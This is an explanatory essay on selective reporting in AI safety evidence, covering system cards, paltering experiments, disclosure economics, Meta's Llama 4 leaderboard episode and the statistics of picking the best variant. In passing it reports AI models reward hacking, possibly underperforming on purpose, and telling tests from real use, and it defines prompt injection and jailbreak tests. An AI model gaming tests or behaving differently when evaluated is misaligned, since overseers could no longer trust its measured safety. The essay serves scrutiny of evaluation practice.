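# Selective reporting and cherry-picking in AI developers' safety evidence

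## What selective reporting is and why it changes what a result proves

Selective reporting means publishing some tests or results and leaving out others, depending on how they came out. Medical researchers have documented it for decades in company-funded drug trials. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI models also test them for safety and largely decide what outsiders can read about the results.

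Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on a new model. The model fails nine of them and passes one, a test of whether it refuses to help a user make a chemical weapon. The developer publishes a report that accurately describes this test and its score and omits the other nine tests. Every sentence in the report is true, but a reader who takes the one result as typical of the model will be badly wrong.

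Developers publish such results in a *system card*, a report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards that some call a model card or model report. The cards cover many topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on the models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement, as well as on safeguards and threat modelling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes its contents as results from "a wide variety of pre-deployment evaluations". Anthropic thus claims that the evaluations were broad, without claiming that the card reports every result.

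Each number in a card comes from one or more *evaluation runs*, each a single execution of a test on one model version under one set of settings. The version may be any *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model from one point in its training, so a developer who has trained only one model still has many versions to test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of checking 1,000 test transcripts for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. The transcripts came from two partly trained checkpoints, the final checkpoint, and a "helpful-only" checkpoint, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

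Auditors, policymakers, journalists, independent analysts and customers all read these documents. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with ten experts on AI evaluation, concludes that auditors currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers are short of time and technical background and often read the reports only at a high level. Journalists read them on deadline; The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), for example, appeared the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Independent analysts go through them section by section, as Mowshowitz did with OpenAI's November card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Customers also compare models on safety, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built a safety index to help them choose (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Readers use these documents to decide,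 among other things, whether to adopt a model, what controls to put around it, and whether a developer has kept to its own safety policy.

### Selection, fabrication and ordinary summary

*Cherry-picking* is selective reporting that favours the conclusion the reporter wants. It is closely related to *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression, which psychologists have studied in experiments. In law, a *half-truth* is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out facts people need to understand it correctly, and a fact is *material* if it would matter to a reasonable person's decision.

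Selective reporting differs from fabrication. A developer who fabricates reports a pass that never happened, and anyone with the test logs can catch the lie by comparing them with the report. The developer in the example above has published nothing that the logs contradict, so someone can catch the omission only by knowing that nine other tests exist.

Selective reporting is hard to tell apart from ordinary summary, since every report leaves things out. A reader can ask whether the developer would have left out the same things if the results had gone the other way. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions to the model in material it reads) from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), explaining that recent models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Readers can assess that reason, and it would apply to any developer's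 model.

Many gaps in safety reports are unrelated to the results. Staufer and colleagues scored twenty evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they described the context of the testing. The average was 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the organisation chose and paid them. Such omissions make a report harder to interpret, but they are weak evidence of selective reporting, because who paid the testers doesn't depend on whether the model passed.

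Selective reporting does not require bad intent. A team that reruns a test after every surprising failure, but never after a surprising success, will end up with a flattering record while believing it has only fixed errors. The incentive to let this happen is clear, and even *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which argues for better model cards, concedes that developers may disclose selectively.

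### Where selection can enter

A developer makes at least five choices before publishing a claim about a model's safety: which tests to run, which version to test, which measure and threshold to use, which runs to report, and how to summarise the result.

The choice of tests can decide a comparison before anyone runs them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed for several areas of machine learning that a different choice of benchmark tasks can significantly change which method appears better. The same is true of safety tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan on reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8% of runs, against 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On resistance to malicious instructions in prompts, however,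 Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the best models listed, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. These are different Google models, so the comparison is loose, but a reader who saw only one of the two tests would form a very different opinion of the company depending on which it was. A developer can't select on the outcome of a test that nobody ran, but can often guess what it would be from a pilot run or the previous model's score.

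Developers can also select which version of a model to report. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) describes picking the best checkpoint from several training attempts as a bad habit in machine learning research, and suggests it as a possible reason why no one can reproduce some published results. A developer who tests many variants in private and publishes the best score does the same thing on a larger scale. In safety testing, versions also differ in their safeguards. Anthropic tested two versions of its model Opus 5 on running covert influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one autonomously, and the fully trained version refused. The helpful-only result helps show what malicious users could do with the model without its safeguards, while the refusals help show how it would respond to ordinary users. A card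 that reported only the refusals would not show whether the model could run such a campaign, and many readers would not notice the omission.

The measure matters as much as the version. OpenAI reports that robustness to one class of prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. That is a gain of less than four percentage points in the success rate, but a roughly eighteen-fold fall in the failure rate, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The number of attacks also affects the score. In one of its jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks. A model that resists 99% of single attacks would resist all of a hundred independent ones only about 37% of the time. All of these numbers can be correct together. Whoever runs an *uplift study*, an experiment that measures how much access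 to a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task, has the same latitude in deciding what counts as performance and how much improvement counts as alarming.

Medical researchers try to prevent this choice by fixing the measure beforehand. A trial's *primary outcome* is the measure its plan names for judging success, and *preregistration* means recording the plan, with a date, before the results are known. *Outcome switching* means replacing, adding to or dropping planned outcomes without saying so, and there are well-documented cases of it.

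Results vary from run to run even when the test, version and measure are fixed, because training and text generation both involve chance. A model that passes a test half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five runs. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* notes that not all researchers average over several runs or give the variance, and its authors report having seen difficult samples excluded from a test. *Publication bias* is the distortion in the published record that results when researchers across a field publish favourable results more often than unfavourable ones.

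The summary is the last place where a developer can report selectively, and a hurried reader may read nothing else. OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven points about the launch. Most describe improvements or new protections, but in one OpenAI reports that the model's monitorability has decreased, meaning that its written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to misbehaviour. The Next Web put that point in its headline. If OpenAI had mentioned it only in a late chapter, the rest of the overview would still have been accurate, but a hurried reader could have missed the decrease.

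### What one reported pass is worth

A small calculation shows how much the choice of results can matter. Assume that a model is either safe or unsafe, that a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, and that test results are independent for each kind of model. The strength of a report as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the report if the model is safe divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is unsafe. A reader multiplies their earlier odds that the model is safe by this ratio to get the odds they should hold after seeing the report.

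| What the developer does | What the reader sees | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names one test in advance and reports it either way | A pass | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 to 1 for "safe" |
| Runs ten tests and reports one pass, whichever it can find | A pass | almost exactly 1 | 0.999 | 1.001 to 1 for "safe" |
| Runs ten tests and reports all of them | Ten passes | 0.349 | 0.00098 | 357 to 1 for "safe" |
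| Runs ten tests and reports every pass but no failure | One pass | 0.000000009 | 0.0098 | 1.1 million to 1 for "unsafe" |

If a safe model passes each of ten independent tests 90% of the time and an unsafe model passes each 50% of the time, a reader who starts at even odds and sees a pass on a test the developer named in advance should put the probability that the model is safe at 64%. If the developer ran all ten tests and would have reported any pass, the reader should stay at about 50%, because even an unsafe model fails all ten only once in 1,024 tries (0.5¹⁰), so the developer will almost always have a pass to report. If the model passes all ten, the probability rises to 99.7%, because each pass multiplies the odds by 1.8 and 1.8¹⁰ is about 357.

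In the last row of the table, the reader knows that the developer ran ten tests and publishes every pass. A card with one pass in it therefore implies nine failures, and the same true sentence becomes strong evidence against the model. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on selective reporting, illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. If they would have reported those three flips regardless of the results, the odds that the coin favours heads are 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06.

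The figure of 357 to 1 is the most fragile in the table because it assumes that the tests are independent. If the ten tests were so alike that a model always passed all or failed all, ten passes would be no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio would fall to 1.8. (A pass picked from the ten would also give a ratio of 1.8, since all ten results would be the same.) Real tests fall somewhere in between, and even a little dependence can greatly reduce the ratio. Suppose that one unsafe model in ten behaves well on every test because it can tell that it is being tested, while the other nine pass each test with probability 0.44, which keeps the average for unsafe models at 0.5. Ten passes would then favour "safe" by only about 3.5 to 1, and no number of further passes could push the ratio above 10 to 1.

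Test results could share a cause of this kind if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, although it had so far found only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI updated the Astra card six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Reporting every result removes the distortion from selection, but ten results that share a weakness are still weaker evidence than they appear.

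### Why the reader needs the rule as well as the results

The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* points out that whether the contestant should switch to the remaining door depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though the contestant sees the same empty room under each rule. If the host always opens a door to an empty room that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize door, switching loses.

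Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that a listener may treat "I was told that U" as equivalent to "U is true" only if the speaker was equally likely to say U in every situation where U holds. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, and Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely. Suppose a developer runs ten tests and reports one. A developer who chose test 4 in advance satisfies the condition, because they will report a pass on test 4 however the model does on the other nine. A developer who waits for the results and picks one of the passes at random does not. They are certain to report test 4 if it is the only pass, but have a one in ten chance of reporting it if the model passes all ten. The report is therefore ten times more likely when the model failed every other test than when it passed them all, which cancels nearly all the favorable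 evidence that the pass would otherwise provide.

The difficulty disappears for a reader who has all the results. Senn (2008) discusses the statistician Philip Dawid's observation that, in Bayesian analysis, it makes no difference whether someone chose a quantity for study before or after looking at the data, because the analysis already accounts for all the data. It hardly matters which of ten results a developer puts in its summary if it also publishes the other nine, because the harm comes from withholding them.

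Readers who cannot see all the results can still interpret the published ones well if the developer truthfully explains how it chose them. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan states that its researchers run each new release on its benchmarks and publish every result. If the company does this, readers do not need to discount a good score there for selection. Tools that collect published scores cannot supply an explanation of how a developer chose its results if the developer has not given one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes one such tool, acknowledges that the tool covers only what can be derived from the published record.

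Readers can also be too suspicious. Yudkowsky warns against using "that evidence was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss whatever one dislikes, and a reader who rejects every developer's result will reject some honest ones. But misplaced trust can do much more harm when the supply of results is large. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will still produce about a hundred tails. A reporter with a reputation for impartiality could persuade an audience that the coin favours tails by truthfully reporting only those flips.

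## Experiments on misleading with true statements and with silence

Someone who truthfully reports only the tails from a long run of coin flips is doing something close to lying. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) list selective reporting among such practices, along with slanting, exaggerating and whitewashing. On their account, someone lies when they intend to deceive, their words are literally false, and the listener comes to believe something untrue. Paltering involves the same intent and false belief, but the words are not literally false.

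The chapter gives an example from Zeckhauser's hobby, tournament bridge. If someone asked about his successes, he might say that he reached the finals when he recently played in the World Pairs Championship. That would be true, but it would leave out that a tenth of the pairs reach the finals and that he more often does worse, which the listener needs to know to judge the result.

Paltering means deliberately misleading people with true statements, but a company can report selectively without intending to mislead. Outsiders who discover that it left out bad results still have to ask why.

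The line between paltering and omission is less settled. Schauer and Zeckhauser count some silences as palters, such as that of a person who shares a celebrity's name and lets others believe they are dealing with the celebrity. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reserves the word for the active use of true statements to mislead, and treats a failure to correct a false belief as lying by omission. By this narrower definition, a developer is paltering if it tries to make a model look safe by publishing the one test the model passed, but at most omitting if it publishes nothing.

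Unlike paltering, omission works only if the other side doesn't ask. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schweitzer and Croson in which people negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who asked no direct question never learned of the fault. Direct questions made sellers far more likely to admit it, though some lied instead. A palter sounds like an answer, so it can satisfy a buyer who would otherwise have kept asking.

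### How often people palter

Schauer and Zeckhauser conjectured that paltering is more common than lying, because it is harder to detect and a palterer who is caught can claim to have been misunderstood. Rogers and colleagues tested part of this idea in two pilot studies and six experiments on negotiation.

In one experiment, 550 online participants imagined selling a used car. The car drove smoothly and had started the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit, but twice in the past year it had failed to start and needed a mechanic. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants chose between telling the truth and lying that it had never had any. The others chose between telling the truth and paltering, which meant mentioning only the smooth drive and the cold start. Telling the truth gave a 30% chance of making the sale and earning a $1 bonus, paltering a 60% chance and lying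 an 80% chance.

Although paltering paid less than lying, 71% of participants offered the palter took it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie. Participants also rated the palter more ethical than the lie (4.05 versus 2.12 on a seven-point scale). The 71% figure is weak evidence of how often people palter in ordinary life, since the researchers wrote the palter and offered only one alternative. The gap between the groups is better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw which option.

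Telling people to be honest does not always prevent paltering. In a later experiment, pairs of participants negotiated over a property by online chat. The researchers told 51 of the buyers to answer a question about their plans accurately and directly. Only 26 did so, and ten paltered. Rogers and colleagues suggest that some people may see paltering as similar to honesty.

The paper's estimate of how often people palter at work comes from a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Of these, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, 57% said they lied by omission and 21% said they told outright lies. About a third considered their palters honest. These figures are self-reported, and executives who had enrolled in a negotiation course may not be typical of managers.

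The survey also has the least certain history of any part of the paper. Harvard later concluded that one of the authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page where the paper's authors record who handled its data, three of her four co-authors say she was involved in collecting the data for the executive survey but not for the other seven studies. The fourth, Zeckhauser, says he does not know. Rogers says he still has the survey's raw data, and he has posted it for others to check. Authors can report replications on the page, but the only message there, from November 2023, is about access to that file. The main experimental results do not depend on the survey, though the replications within the paper come from the same team.

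### What happens when the target finds out

Rogers and colleagues tested how paltering affects its target by having 80 students each sell an imaginary property, face to face, to a buyer the researchers had trained. The land was worth $36–44 million for housing and more than $60 million for commercial development, and the buyer secretly planned to develop it commercially. When the student asked about this, the buyer admitted it, lied, or paltered by saying that their firm had only ever developed residential property.

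| What the buyer did | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter worked about as well as the lie. Until the researchers revealed the buyer's plan, sellers trusted the paltering buyers as much as the honest ones. Afterwards, trust fell by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale among sellers who had met a palterer and by 2.24 among those who had met a liar. In an online version with 155 participants, people also trusted an exposed palterer about as little as an exposed liar. The difference in trust between palterers and liars was not statistically significant in either study. But the samples were small and liars did slightly worse on several measures, so people may well judge lying a little more harshly.

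Palterers judge their own honesty much more favorably than their targets do. In the chat experiment, buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated it at 2.8 after learning about the property's prospects. Rogers and colleagues attribute the gap to palterers focusing on the truth of their words while targets focus on the false impression those words left. A company that defends a misleading report by pointing out that every sentence was true may therefore be sincere and still fail to persuade the people it misled.

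It is less clear whether paltering benefits the negotiator. Among pairs in the chat experiment that reached a deal, buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more in the imaginary currency than buyers told to be honest. But 15% of the pairs with a buyer told to palter failed to agree, compared with 2% of the others, and when these failures are included, the two groups of buyers earned almost the same. Only eight pairs failed to agree in total, so it is uncertain how much failed deals offset the gains from paltering. The researchers also revealed the deception every time, whereas many palters outside a laboratory are never discovered. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of paltering depends on how often it is discovered.

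Paltering is unlikely to be detected, which is an argument for heavy penalties. In their 2007 working paper, also called *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that sanctions for proven, harmful paltering should be at least as severe as those for lying. In their 2009 chapter, they put more weight on small penalties that people will actually impose, such as a gradual loss of reputation. They argue that almost everyone palters sometimes and that few people want to accuse someone of dishonesty on uncertain evidence.

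People who palter also judge themselves more harshly when they are answering a direct question. In the last experiment, with 255 participants, those who imagined paltering about a car's engine in answer to a question rated their own ethics at 2.74 out of 7, compared with 3.41 for those who imagined volunteering the same words. Those answering a question also felt more obliged to disclose the fault. People who write safety reports mostly choose which questions to answer, so they may feel little of this obligation until an auditor asks about a particular test.

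### Why silence should reveal the worst

People can easily mislead by leaving things out, but economists have argued that readers should treat every omission as bad news, and that sellers who foresee this will disclose nearly everything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this *unravelling* argument in 1981.

Suppose five sellers have goods worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. Each seller knows the value of their goods and can prove it at no cost, but cannot fake the proof. Buyers know all this, but not which seller has which goods, and will pay a silent seller the average value of all the silent sellers' goods.

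If every seller stays silent, buyers pay the average value, $60. The seller with $100 goods does better by proving their value, which lowers the average among the silent sellers to $50. The $80 seller then has even more reason to disclose, and the average falls to $40. The $60 seller discloses next, which lowers it to $30, so the $40 seller discloses too. Only the $20 seller is left, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's goods are worth $20.

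The same reasoning would apply to safety tests if every developer had run the same known test. A developer with a middling score would publish it so that people didn't assume it was terrible, and no regulator would need to require publication.

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that the argument fails if the silent party may have nothing to disclose. Suppose there are ten sellers, two at each of the five values, and only one seller in each pair has proof. The five without proof have to stay silent, and their goods are worth $60 on average. If the $20 and $40 sellers with proof also stay silent, the seven silent sellers have goods worth $360 in total, or about $51 each. The $40 seller with proof would get only $40 by disclosing, so he stays silent. The $60 seller with proof still gains by disclosing, so the unravelling stops there.

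The more likely it is that a seller has no proof, the more a seller gains by staying silent. The table shows the result for the same five values, assuming that whether a seller has proof is unrelated to what the goods are worth.

| Chance that a seller has no proof | Sellers with proof who stay silent | Price for a silent seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 | $20 |
| 10% | $20 | $34 |
| 50% | $20 and $40 | $51 |
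| 90% | $20 and $40 | $59 |

Even a 10% chance that a seller has no proof raises the price of the worst goods from $20 to $34. Buyers make the best estimate they can, but sellers with bad news still benefit because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers with no news. Part of that benefit comes at the expense of sellers with good products but no proof, who receive less than their goods are worth on average.

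Readers of a system card are usually in the same position as Dye's buyers. If the card gives no result for a dangerous capability, they cannot tell whether the developer ran a test and disliked the result or never ran one. A list of every test the developer had run, even without the scores, would remove much of this ambiguity, because readers could see which results were missing and ask why. It would not help with tests that the developer avoided because it expected to dislike the results.

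### How people read silence in practice

Dye's buyers draw the right conclusion from what they know. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests whether real people do the same in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, learns a number and either shows it to a second player, the receiver, or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is more accurate. Dye's problem does not arise because the sender always has the number, so a receiver who sees nothing should infer that it is low.

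Unravelling was incomplete. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they expected of each other. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected more generous guesses could withhold more. Receivers acted largely in line with their own beliefs, but many overestimated silent senders' numbers.

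Withholding evidence can be worthwhile when some readers are credulous. In the earlier example of five sellers who all have proof, suppose half the buyers infer nothing from silence and offer a silent seller $60. The other half know that only the $20 and $40 sellers are silent, and offer $30. The average offer is then $45, so the $40 seller does better by staying silent, and the credulous buyers pay twice what the goods are worth on average.

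The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. People who promptly learn what was withheld each time have a chance to correct their guesses. Readers of safety reports seldom get that chance, since an omitted result may surface years later or not at all. Professional auditors may be more suspicious than players in a simple game, but unlike the players, they don't know whether a result exists. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

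Suspicion also leads to mistakes. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a listener who can reject every statement that might be a palter, but who then also rejects 10% of the honest ones. If 5% of statements are palters, a listener who believes everything is mistaken 5% of the time, and one who rejects every suspect statement is mistaken 9.5% of the time. If 10% are palters, the figures are 10% and 9%. When the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, rejecting every suspect statement is better only if more than about one statement in eleven is a palter. If being misled is ten times as harmful as doubting an honest statement, as it might be when the statement concerns a dangerous product, the threshold falls to about one in a hundred.

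## Llama 4 and the private testing of model variants

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 family of AI models and offered one of them, Maverick, for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) praised Maverick's performance for the cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second in the best-known public ranking of chatbots. The statement was true, but many readers misunderstood it. The downloadable Maverick was a different version, and it ranked 32nd a week later.

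The ranking records which answers people prefer, so a high place in it is no evidence that a model is safe. The case matters here because outsiders counted the versions a developer had tested privately, and because the statistics of choosing among versions are the same for any noisy test.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Researchers from several universities launched the ranking, Chatbot Arena, in May 2023, and its operators are now called LMArena. A visitor to the site types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By 2025 the site had collected about three million votes.

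The site scores models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and online games, because a simple win rate would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. The method gives each model *i* a strength β*ᵢ* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability 1/(1 + e^(β*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ*)). The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then rescales them so that a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its battles, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Many people still call the scores "Elo", after the older rating system that the site used at first.

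Each score is an estimate that depends partly on luck. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate that a score based on *n* votes against equal opponents has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 347/√*n* points, or about 6 points for 3,000 votes.

### The version Meta listed and the version it released

The site accurately listed Meta's entry as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but even careful readers missed the label's significance. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison first reported that Maverick was in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added a correction, explaining that he had overlooked the words "experimental chat version" in Meta's announcement. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users also assumed that the ranking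 was for the standard Maverick model.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In them, the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With the site's "style control" setting on, which adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. That is still far above the other version's 32nd place, so either the adjustment is incomplete or the two versions differed in more than style. The thirty-place drop probably exaggerates the difference in quality, though, since The Decoder notes that the gaps between models' scores are often marginal.

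Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. It adds that Meta gave no warning that the result did not apply to the freely available version. LMArena similarly wrote, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

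Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He said users were seeing uneven quality because hosting services had not yet set the models up properly. That might explain some of the poor results elsewhere, but not why Meta publicised the score of a version it wasn't releasing.

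Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account later, as he was leaving to found his own company. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks "to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Meta's announcement supports his claim about different models, since it attributes the Arena score to the chat version and the other benchmark results to Maverick itself. If LeCun is also right about the motive, the announcement used true statements to mislead. His remark is the most direct evidence of intent, but it comes from one departing executive. The newsletter Interconnects' *Llama 4* went further and called the results "fake", which is too strong because voters did give the experimental version that score.

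### How researchers counted the private variants

Chatbot Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues learned of this when they asked the operators why the site showed their own models to users less often than other models. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest in the outcome.

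The site's public data leave out battles with private models, so the researchers ran a program that took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day, and asked the models who they were and who had trained them. The site discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity. As a further precaution, the program then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie.

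On the main leaderboard, the output of 27 private models identified them as Meta's, compared with ten for Google and seven for Amazon. Another 16 private Meta models appeared on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. One of the 27, code-named "kronus", named Meta 73 times, but two others did so only once each. Companies also build models on top of Llama, and such a model could wrongly name Meta as its maker. The true number could also be higher, because 14 private models never identified their maker. Chatbot Arena's operators have not confirmed the number, but they said that it had "helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4", as it had many other developers, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors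 Meta*. LMArena later listed what it saw as factual errors in the study, and the figure of 27 was not among them.

The researchers could not see the private models' scores, and they do not know whether Meta chose the experimental Maverick because it had scored highest. The number of private models therefore shows that Meta had an unusually good opportunity to pick a flattering result, but not how much it gained from it.

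### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits *N* equally good variants and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the true level plus a chance error, so the highest score is probably above the true level.

Singh and colleagues give a short proof that the highest of several independent scores is, on average, higher than a single score. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at or below x. The highest of *N* independent scores is at or below x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^N. When F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x), so the highest score is more likely than a single score to exceed x. On average it is higher by the area between the two curves, ∫(F(x) − F(x)^N)dx, which is zero only if the scores contain no chance error.

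If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of two scores is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, the best of ten by 1.54, and the best of fifty by 2.25. The first few variants therefore add most of the bias, and the fiftieth adds little.

The team also tried this on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

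LMArena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and the gap between their scores could indeed easily be luck. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this does not rebut the researchers' argument that a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the luck. The gap between the two larger models is harder to interpret because it may combine luck with a real difference.

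### How much private testing helps

The two sides give very different figures for the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary box but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after fifty variants with 3,000 votes each.

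Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the variants. LMArena's figure assumes they are identical. Under that assumption, the appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 18 points, using a formula that somewhat overstates the bias, and the bell-curve estimate above is 14. The researchers get much larger gains by assuming that the variants also differ in quality, which they consider more realistic.

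If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers' illustrative value, the best of fifty would score about 47 points above the average variant. Roughly 43 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and only 4 would be luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena's side of the dispute, objects to the researchers' simulation on these grounds and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

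That is a good answer to the charge that the whole gain is an illusion, but a weaker one to the charge of unfairness. In one of the researchers' simulations, a developer with a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger rival because it alone can test several variants and choose among them. LMArena replies that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could test several variants. Even with equal access, a company that can afford to train dozens of variants has more to choose from.

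Neither argument justifies Meta's score of 1417, which reflected voters' preference for the experimental version rather than for the model that people could download.

### What the operators changed

Before the dispute, LMArena published a score once a model had collected 2,000 votes, counting from the start of its private testing. The votes that helped a developer choose a variant could therefore also count towards its public score and bias it upwards. New votes only dilute this bias, although LMArena argued that they quickly make it vanish. If a developer picks a variant based on 3,000 votes and it receives 3,000 more after release, about half the original bias remains in the combined score.

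LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes after release. Under the policy it published in September 2025, LMArena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes. LMArena does not specify in the policy how many votes are enough, or whether it then discards the earlier ones.

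The same policy restricts the leaderboard to generally available models. LMArena had already claimed that this was always its rule, which is hard to reconcile with its listing of the experimental Maverick.

The researchers had asked the site to go further by permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants each developer could test, perhaps to three at a time. Under the September policy, developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Readers can get a more reliable score for the released model, but they still can't see how many other variants the developer tested or how those scored.

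### The same choice in a safety test

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model on 200 prompts each, and every variant has a true harmful-response rate of 5%. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. The lowest of the ten measured rates would be about 2.8% on average. A developer who reported only that variant could publish a rate little more than half the true one without making up any numbers.

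The table compares this test with Chatbot Arena, assuming in both cases that the variants are equally good.

| Variants tested | Average gain in the best Arena score (3,000 votes each) | Average of the lowest harmful-response rate (200 prompts each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4 points | 4.1% |
| 5 | 7 points | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10 points | 2.8% |
| 27 | 13 points | 2.2% |
| 50 | 14 points | 1.9% |

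The distortion in the safety test is large because 200 prompts are too few to measure a 5% rate precisely. With 3,000 prompts per variant, the lowest of ten measured rates would average about 4.4%.
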